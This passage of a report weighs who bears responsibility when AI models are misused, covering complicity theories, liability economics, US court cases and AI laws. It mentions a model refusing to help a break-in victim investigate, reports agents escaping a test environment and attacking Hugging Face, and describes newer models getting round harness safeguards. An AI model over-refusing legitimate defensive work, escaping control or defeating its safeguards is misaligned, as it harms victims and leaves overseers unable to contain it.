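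Coeckelbergh (2020) similarly objects in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that the general idea of distributed responsibility doesn't specify how to divide it, and that some parties may deserve a larger share. One solution is to assign different kinds of responsibility to different parties. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests that when an autonomous weapon breaks the laws of war, the designer might compensate the victims and the commander's career might suffer, while criminal liability is reserved for others. In the hospital case, the extortionist could go to prison and the developer could pay compensation.

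The obvious objection to Floridi is that he holds people responsible for things they could not have known about. He calls the objection reasonable and says that some cases are tragic and responsibility in them is unfair. In other cases, he says, everyone can learn the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists can, and the rule is meant to prevent harm rather than punish.

Advance warning helps the cyclists because they can tell when there are three of them. But a developer warned that it will be held responsible for any harm its product contributes to still doesn't know which products or features will turn out badly, so it may build less. Floridi recognises this danger and compares the remedy to insurance, which lets people take reasonable risks. His proposal is much more convincing as a rule about who must help to put things right than as a judgement about who is to blame.

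### When someone else swaps in a stronger model

Happe and colleagues test the point about knowledge with a thought experiment. A security agent usually combines a language model with a harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to tools and sets its limits. Different people may make the two parts. Suppose a toolmaker builds a harness with the best safeguards available, so that the agent won't attack systems outside its assignment. Later a user replaces the model, or the model's provider upgrades it. The harness hasn't changed, but the new model can get round the safeguards, so the agent can now do things the toolmaker never intended. Suppose also that nobody could reasonably have anticipated this when the toolmaker built the harness.

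They conclude that blaming the toolmaker is problematic because it would date his responsibility back to a time when he lacked the knowledge and power that blame requires. He still contributed causally, and he may still have duties that come with his role. Their safeguards are against accidents, but the same reasoning applies when a user deliberately swaps the model to attack someone.

The verdict seems right if the last supposition holds, but it is unclear how often it does. Happe and Cito built a research agent called Cochise, whose results improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. Anyone who releases a harness now should expect users to run it with a much stronger model within a year or so. The developer may not know how a later model will defeat a particular safeguard, but on Thompson's standard he only has to know that this kind of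 failure is likely.

A toolmaker who was blameless at release can also become blameworthy later. If he learns that a new model defeats his safeguards and continues as before, he is making a new decision with knowledge he previously lacked. If he runs the agent as a service, he can refuse to connect it to the new model until he has fixed the problem. If he has published the code, he can still warn users and issue a corrected version, although he can't make anyone install it.

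Happe and colleagues recommend that toolmakers try at least two models and, at release, name the exact versions they tested. They also recommend stating which actions the harness will refuse and which it cannot reliably refuse, because those depend on the model. Someone who then puts in an untested model knows that she is going beyond what the toolmaker checked, and takes on more of the responsibility. A provider that upgrades the model that other people's tools run on is in a similar position, and probably knows more than they do about what the new version can do.

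### Many hands inside and outside the company

This report has so far treated "the developer" as a single party, but a model is the work of hundreds of people. That brings back the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied it to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and companies claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning makes these barriers higher.

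When someone misuses an AI system, the company may be tempted to blame the user by pointing out that he broke its terms of service, much as people blame the computer for an accident with no obvious culprit. Nissenbaum distinguishes liability from accountability. The search for someone liable can stop once someone has been found to take the blame and pay, and everyone else escapes responsibility. Accountability, as she uses the word, applies to everyone connected with the outcome.

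Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that people tend to confuse under the name "many hands". In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The hospital case looks like fragmented responsibility. The extortionist is responsible for the attack and the ransom. A manager who released the agent without account monitoring might be responsible for how easy the attack was, and a software firm that ignored a warning might be responsible for the flaw remaining unfixed.

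Thompson thinks investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, people may rightly call that failure one of the most important causes. A person's responsibility also depends on how far he could have acted otherwise. A junior engineer who trained one part of a model had fewer options than the executive who set the release date. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, would have investigators first work out what every person and artefact contributed, and then assign responsibility only to people.

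Even so, Thompson admits that the harm an organisation does can exceed what its members could individually answer for. He proposes that an organisation name particular people in advance to find and correct flaws in how it works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine. At an AI company, an employee on the safety team may understand the model very well but depends on the company for her salary. An outside auditor has less to lose by objecting but may not be given enough information to know when to object.

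### Degrees of complicity

Complicity is a person's responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. According to Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz starts from the common-sense assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. In a large group, every member may be able to deny both. Kutz therefore argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they intentionally participate in, even if their own contribution made no difference.

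Kutz gives the example of a bank robbery, planned by two partners, in which a guard dies. The partners recruit a driver who knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank, and one of them buys a shotgun from a dealer who neglects to check his police record. The driver has joined in the robbery but the dealer has not, although his carelessness made it possible. In a later chapter, Kutz discusses people who merely facilitate a wrong, under the heading of "problematic accountability".

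Like the dealer, most AI developers do not share the extortionist's aim and would usually prefer not to have him as a customer. An account that bases responsibility on participation therefore has trouble holding them responsible. That may count in its favour if one thinks a careless seller and an accomplice do different kinds of wrong. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, finds Kutz's principle attractive but argues that it should be expanded.

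Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a broader account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They hold that someone is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to another person's wrong and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose, though it is worse if she does. Her blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, how much her contribution matters to it, and how freely and knowingly she made it. On their account, a company that sells a security agent to anyone with a credit card would be more complicit than one that checks its customers but is deceived by a forged document. The university researcher who published a training method would be less complicit than either company.

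Lepora and Goodin also hold that an act can be complicit and still be right. They discuss the aid agencies that worked in refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide, where people who had taken part in the killing controlled much of the camps and benefited from the supplies. An agency that stayed was helping the perpetrators, but it was also keeping innocent refugees alive, and it might have been right to stay. A developer could similarly admit that its agent will help some extortionists, and release it because it will help many more defenders. It would still owe something to the extortionists' victims and have a reason to keep looking for ways to make the agent less useful to extortionists.

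### Whether every toolmaker is guilty

Critics say that if makers are responsible for any misuse they can foresee, everyone who makes anything is guilty. Hammer makers, for example, know that a few customers will use hammers to hit people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether mobile phone manufacturers should have anticipated that people would use their phones in roadside bombs.

But foreseeability is only one of five required conditions. Phone makers contributed causally to the bombings, the harm was grave, and after the first few bombs they could foresee more. But they had no practical way to tell a bomber's phone from anyone else's, and a phone that couldn't receive a signal from far away would be useless. Hammer makers are in much the same position. Neither shares responsibility, because neither could reasonably have acted differently.

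The conditions can also change whether a particular toolmaker shares responsibility. If police showed a phone company that one dealer was supplying the bombers, and the company kept shipping to him, it would share responsibility from then on. What the company sells a product for matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kirsten Martin's argument that a company that sells a system into a particular setting, such as sentencing in court, is obliged to understand the ethical implications of its use there. A firm that markets an agent for breaking into computers has chosen a particular setting, unlike a phone maker.

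Williams-Jones also warns about the word "guilty", because researchers stop talking about risks when people use "dual use" as an accusation. A developer that expects to be condemned for recording a possible misuse has a reason not to record it, and then nobody can act on it. Defenders of shared responsibility should therefore be slower to blame developers who looked for misuses and reported what they found than those who deliberately avoided looking.

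The phrase "reasonable cost" raises a more serious difficulty. Two honest people can accept all five conditions and still disagree about whether a month's delay, or losing a tenth of the lawful users, is too much to ask. The developer usually makes that judgement itself, before release. It pays for the precautions, while other people suffer most of the harm if it takes too few.

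## The view that public authorities should set the limits

When a company decides that its model is safe enough to sell, it also decides how much risk to impose on people who will never use the model. Supporters of public limits object to leaving that decision to companies, even careful ones.

The company that sells a security agent and the customer who buys it both get something in exchange for the risk. If an extortionist uses the agent to attack a hospital, the patients are put at risk without any benefit or any chance to refuse. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a bargain an externality, and they expect the people making the bargain to take too little care over it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta made a similar point when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. He wrote in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that people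 who rely on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds a model back for a month may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement was about AI that builds better AI, not misuse, but it shows that some people who run these companies wanted a government's help to slow down.

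Companies also risk breaking competition law if they set the limits among themselves. The law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they supply, and a court might see an agreement to delay a dangerous model in much the same way. A bill described by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) would let companies coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models, provided that their only purpose is to reduce security risks and they give written notice first. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the answer, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A requirement matters because, if holding back is voluntary, developers that refuse gain customers.

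Another argument for this view is that companies lack the standing to set their own limits. "No industry gets to police itself," says Representative Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, which Congress left to regulate itself, with bad results. Companies would lack this standing even if they judged risks well, because nobody elected them and the people they endanger can't vote them out.

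This argument applies to withholding capabilities as much as to releasing them. When Anthropic's model refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, a private company's policy determined how the victim could defend itself. A legislature might well order developers to give hospitals more access to such models. So someone can want public authorities to decide and still want fewer restrictions than companies now impose.

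Governments also have their own interests. Some buy or build tools for breaking into computers. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). And a government answers only to its own voters, while the hospital may be in another country.

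### Knowledge, incumbents and borders

Opponents of public limits say that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. A developer works with its model for months before anyone outside sees it, while a new government office starts with hardly any staff. One critic of the July bill titled an essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The existing federal testing centre has also had difficulties. It has changed its name twice and is still part of the Commerce Department, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026).

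Private inspectors could supply the knowledge that public authorities need. Under the July bill, each of the largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to inspect them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) supported an earlier draft, arguing that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. But the verifiers would depend on the developers for business, which again raises Thompson's difficulty that overseers need both knowledge and independence. The bill seems intended to address this by requiring a federal watchdog to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

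The objection is weaker where a regulator only has to find out what a model will do. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the same watchdog, posed as attackers and tested four leading chatbots. In under 12 hours each time, they obtained usable plans for setting off a bomb and for attacking the electricity network. They didn't need to know how to build a chatbot to do this, though they would need to know much more to tell a developer how to train one.

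Opponents also say that rules favour companies already in the market. A large company can pay for lawyers and audits with a tiny share of its income, while a new rival would need a much larger share. OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Anthropic has since written its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* gives the bill's threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators have reason to ask who would struggle to comply with a rule, although a big company's support doesn't make the rule bad.

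Most drafters exempt smaller companies. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a company must publish a safety framework once it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must retain a verifier once those figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion. According to a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, this lets smaller innovators spend their time building. The exemptions also leave the lightest supervision on the companies that could least afford to compensate anyone they harm.

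The third objection is that limits in one country may not bind developers in another. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules wherever it is based, so a large market gives a government some power over foreign developers. But anyone can download an open-weight model from a foreign site without buying anything. International agreement doesn't look close. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

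The same problem exists inside the United States, where the federal government has opposed state rules on advanced AI. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. California is better placed than most states to do this because many of the leading developers are there. Even a limit that binds only those developers can give defenders more time, as long as the developers' models stay ahead of everyone else's.

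### Paying afterwards or restricting beforehand

Public authorities have two main ways to make developers careful. They can make developers pay for harm after it happens (liability), or they can forbid or set conditions on what developers do before it happens (prior restriction).

Liability can deter efficiently because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows best what they cost. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic rule for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his rule, a person is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the loss from an accident multiplied by its probability. Strict liability gives the company a reason to make the same comparison, since it pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Courts need to act only when something has gone wrong, and the victims receive money, which a fine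 or a ban doesn't give them.

The economist Steven Shavell explained the limits of liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to run. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both of these problems arise when AI is misused.

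Suppose a developer sells a security agent without checking its customers, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody uses it for an attack that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. Checking customers would cost $10 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, reducing the expected damage to $10 million. The checks would prevent $30 million of expected damage a year for $10 million, so the developer ought to make them.

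Assume the law makes the developer pay for all the damage. Whether it makes the checks then depends on how much it owns.

| | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could pay after an attack | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Expected payment without checks | $40 million | $4 million |
| Expected payment with checks | $10 million | about $1 million |
| Cost of checks plus expected payment | $20 million | about $11 million |

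The richer developer saves $20 million by making the checks. The poorer one would lose about $7 million by making them, because bankruptcy would spare it from paying nine-tenths of the damages. It would therefore spend at most about $3 million on a precaution worth $30 million to everyone else. If the attack does happen, its victims will get ten cents for every dollar they lost. The user who carried it out probably can't pay either, and may be somewhere no court can reach.

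Liability can fail to deter even a rich company, because victims may be unable to prove which model an intruder used. He may have spread the work over several models, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no records with its developer. If victims can prove the connection in only one case in four, the $5 billion developer expects to pay $10 million in damages without checks and $2.5 million with them. The checks save it $7.5 million but cost $10 million, so it doesn't make them either. Courts could restore the richer developer's incentive by quadrupling the damages in the cases that victims do prove, but this wouldn't change the poorer developer's incentive.

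Legislators could require every developer to carry insurance for the full $2 billion. An insurer that could see whether a developer checks its customers would charge at least $40 million without checks and as little as $10 million with them. That difference gives the poorer developer the right incentive, but a developer that can't afford the premium has to leave the market, so compulsory insurance partly restricts developers before any harm occurs. Insurers would also have to set premiums for attacks that have never happened.

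The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the much larger harm that the developer had risked and could never have paid for. In the example, an attack that did $50 million of damage could cost the developer far more than that, while the developer could still pay. This works only if smaller disasters come first and somebody can prove what caused them.

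A regulator can avoid all these difficulties by ordering the checks in advance, but it has to be right about the risk. If ten developers sell agents and only one agent is good enough to carry out the attack, ordering all ten to run the checks costs $100 million but prevents only $30 million of expected damage. Restriction is most attractive when the harm is very large, hard to trace or irreversible, and when precautions are cheap. Liability is better suited to moderate harms by companies that can pay, especially where the company knows much more than the regulator.

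### How courts treat suppliers of misused products

American courts had to decide when a supplier is liable for its customers' wrongdoing long before anyone misused a language model. Four Supreme Court cases provide most of the guidance, although they concern copyright, terrorism and guns.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy films and programmes from television. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a seller of copying equipment is not liable for customers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. The test depends on what the product can be used for, and hardly at all on the proportion of customers who break the law. A general-purpose AI model would pass it easily. But the Court also noted that Sony's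 only contact with its customers came at the sale, whereas a developer that runs its model as a service has contact with them at every request.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) involved file-sharing software. By the studios' evidence, nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The software also had lawful uses, which might have protected its distributors under *Sony*. But the Court held unanimously that a company is liable for its users' infringement if its statements or other active steps show that it distributed a product to promote unlawful use. Grokster and a second company had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for copied music. They had also made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising revenue grew with use of the software. The Court added that a failure to filter would not be enough for liability without other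 evidence of intent. On similar reasoning, a company that advertised an image editor as a way to undress classmates would probably be liable, but one that only failed to include a filter might not be.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting its supporters use their services and by recommending its content. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack, which would have required them to participate in it consciously, voluntarily and culpably so as to help it succeed. They knew that the group was among their billions of users, but they treated it like everyone else and had no special connection with the attack. The decision makes it hard to hold a developer liable as an accomplice merely because it knows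 that some customers are criminals. A developer that kept serving an account after seeing it plan an attack on a particular hospital would be much closer to participating.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A 2005 federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, but not if they knowingly broke a law on gun sales and so caused the harm. Mexico argued that the makers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers took part in those sales and wanted them to happen. Mexico had accused the makers of failing to supervise dealers but had not identified particular illegal sales they had helped with. The Court treated this as indifference rather than assistance. It contrasted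 the makers with a drug company in a 1943 case that had actively pushed sales of morphine to a doctor in quantities too large for any legitimate practice.

These decisions favour developers, but they cover only part of the law. In each, the Court asked when a supplier is liable for someone else's wrongdoing. A hospital could instead sue a developer for the developer's own carelessness. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and so caused the loss. Congress has protected gun makers from most claims of this kind, but AI developers have no equivalent protection.

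### New liability rules and California's suit against OpenAI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The change is therefore modest and doesn't make a developer liable for misuse, but it removes an excuse that becomes more tempting as models do more on their own.

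The European Union goes further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires national laws to treat software, including AI, as a product and to hold manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable uses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if the claimant shows that it is likely. This addresses the problem of proof in the numerical example, but not the problem of defendants who can't pay the damages.

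Under the Directive, a third party's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a software maker remains liable when an intruder exploits a defect in its program. It is less clear that a model is defective because it works well for a criminal. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a patient injured by the attack could claim, but the hospital couldn't claim for its locked records. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

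On 16 November 2026, California brought the most prominent case so far, over an incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. This was not misuse, because no user had asked the agents to do it. But the state must show much the same things about OpenAI as a victim of misuse would, above all that the company could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

In a complaint, the California Attorney General says that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, running on experimental models that OpenAI had deliberately left without the safeguards it puts in its public ones. The state says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI later admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.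 The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

The state relies on two old and flexible parts of California law, unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the first, it says that OpenAI made misleading promises about safety. Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river, and California courts have applied it to products before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. That case depended on what the companies had promoted, whereas this one concerns what OpenAI did in its own tests.

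Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A court that granted this would find fault with OpenAI's past conduct and restrict its future conduct, so liability and restriction are not always clearly separate. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If every lab has the problem, that may be a good reason to prefer one rule for all of them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care in July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

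### The restrictions themselves

A prior restriction can apply to a model's capabilities, its uses, or the developer's process for testing, documentation and reporting. Most of the recent laws on advanced models apply to the developer's process.

| Law or proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor's veto in 2024 | Process, plus a ban on releasing models with dangerous capabilities |
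| California SB 53 | In force | Process |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Process |
| EU nudification ban | In force | A capability offered as a product, and its use |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Process, plus emergency orders against dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Capability, through licences |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Process and capability |

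SB 1047 would have applied to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. Ng compared this to holding motor manufacturers liable for bombs that other people build with their motors.

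Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He had a point about size, but a developer knows how much computation it plans to use before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

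SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops the ban on release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, but they decide how much risk is acceptable. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements the law to matter for AI governance around the world.

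Under the EU AI Act, anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

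The EU's ban on nudification apps, which applies from 2 December 2026, is much more direct. It adds to the AI Act's short list of forbidden practices and also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. Companies may not offer systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and people may not use AI systems to make them. In the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safeguards against such images, so that general image editors could stay on the market. Fines for forbidden practices can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million. Regulators had already opened investigations into the social network X over such images.

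Three proposals before the US Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, would instead restrict the states for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

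Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The original went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and she published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July version would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also need a verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts help with weapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", which builds marginal risk into the definition. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

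Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, whereas under an emergency order the government has to show that the model is too dangerous. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent organisations, not the government, would do the checks.

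The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before employees use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. No other proposal applies so directly to capability, and this is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. OpenAI released one model and dropped its successor within a month in 2026, so companies could release and replace many models before the evaluators started work.

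The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would cover agents that break into a company on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If an extortionist tells the same agent to break into a hospital, the agent is doing what its user intended, so the hospital might have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

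## Does the user's free choice relieve the maker?

When an extortionist uses an AI model to lock a hospital's records, the developer may argue that the extortionist's free decision breaks the connection between the model and the harm. Lawyers call such a decision a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. Nearly everyone accepts that this argument is sometimes right, but people disagree about whether it works for someone who supplied the means.

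### Petrol on a dying fire

H. L. A. Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré gave the standard account of when a later act relieves the first person in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a light breeze fans the flames and a forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying when a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire, and the first man caused only a small fire in the bracken. On Hart and Honoré's account, the stranger's act relieves the first man if it is free, deliberate and informed. If a small child or someone acting at gunpoint had poured the petrol, the first man would still have caused the forest fire.

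Extraordinary coincidences also relieve people of responsibility. Someone who knocks a man down has caused his bruises, but not his death if a tree happens to fall on him while he lies there. An ordinary event, such as a light breeze, doesn't relieve anyone.

Hart and Honoré thought judges and everyone else already look for causes this way. When people trace a disaster backwards, they tend to stop at a deliberate human act, because it explains the harm better than the conditions that made it possible. English criminal courts still reason like this. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's conviction for manslaughter because the man who died was an adult who had knowingly chosen to inject himself. Supplying the heroin was still a crime. A developer could likewise be cleared of responsibility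 for a harm and still have done wrong by supplying the means.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth turned the idea into a moral principle in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a distant city with nuclear weapons unless a lawyer named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth argued that if Abrams refuses and the terrorists destroy the city, he is not morally responsible for the deaths, even though he knew what would happen and could have prevented it. Under Gewirth's principle of the intervening action, a person is not morally responsible for a harm if their conduct leads to it only through the act of someone else who knows the circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth compared Abrams with Martin Luther King Jr., whose critics blamed him for the violence that broke out when he led civil rights demonstrations.

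Both examples are convincing, but neither Abrams nor King gave the wrongdoers the means to do harm. As Gewirth worded it, the principle would also clear a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his wife, because the husband knows the circumstances and intends her death. Hardly anyone would clear the shopkeeper, so the principle needs a limit. It is most convincing when it protects people from having to do wrong, or give up something they have a right to do, because somebody else threatens harm. A company usually has a right to sell its product, but not to every customer on any terms.

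### Unlocked doors and drunk customers

Courts, too, sometimes hold a careless person liable for harm that someone else freely chose to do. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper without locking the front door, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. Although the thief acted freely, the Court of Appeal made the decorator pay because people lock doors to keep thieves out. His position was much like that of the night guard at the bank. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, has a similar rule. Someone whose conduct was careless because it made a crime likely is not relieved of liability when another person commits that crime.

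The exception applies only to someone who already has such a duty. The decorator had one because he was in charge of the house, but a passer-by who noticed the open door would have had no such duty to the householder.

A supplier can also be liable for handing something to the wrong person, which American lawyers call negligent entrustment. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a Florida shop had sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk filled in the federal form for him. He shot his former girlfriend and paralysed her. The state's supreme court held that the seller in such a case could be liable to the victim, even though somebody else fired the gun. Liability depends on what the supplier knew, or should have known, about the particular customer, so a developer's position gets worse as requests that suggest misuse accumulate on an account.

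In *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that the intervention of another agent doesn't in itself remove the first person's responsibility for the outcome. Suppose a farmer leaves a gate open, knowing that his bull will get out and gore somebody. His neighbour leaves a gate open, knowing that a murderer will come through it and kill somebody. If both men were equally sure of the result and could as easily have shut the gate, it is hard to see why the murderer's guilt would make the neighbour less to blame than the farmer.

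A defender of Gewirth can reply that Abrams, too, was sure of the result and could have prevented it. Anyone who agrees with Zimmerman must clear Abrams in some other way, most naturally by saying that torturing his mother to prevent it was too much to ask of him. That seems a better explanation anyway, since it also accounts for the guilt of the shopkeeper, who could have prevented the murder by giving up one sale.

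On Zimmerman's view, the user's freedom still matters somewhat. People are harder to predict than bulls, and a developer usually knows much less about what a stranger will do than the neighbour knew about the murderer. But then the user's choice matters only because it affects what the developer could foresee and prevent, so it doesn't excuse a developer who could easily have done both.

### Doing, enabling and allowing

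The kind of contribution a person makes may also matter. If a man is asleep at the bottom of a hill, someone who pushes a heavy cart down at him does harm. Someone who sees the cart already rolling and fails to stop it allows harm. Someone who removes a stone that would have stopped the cart enables harm.

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but they disagree about enabling. Samuel Rickless argued in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011) that enabling is morally equivalent to allowing. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), Christian Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Gerhard Øverland asked ordinary people who should compensate the victim in such cases, and found that they treated enabling as distinct from both doing and allowing. Such a survey may predict how a jury will react, but it can't settle which view is correct.

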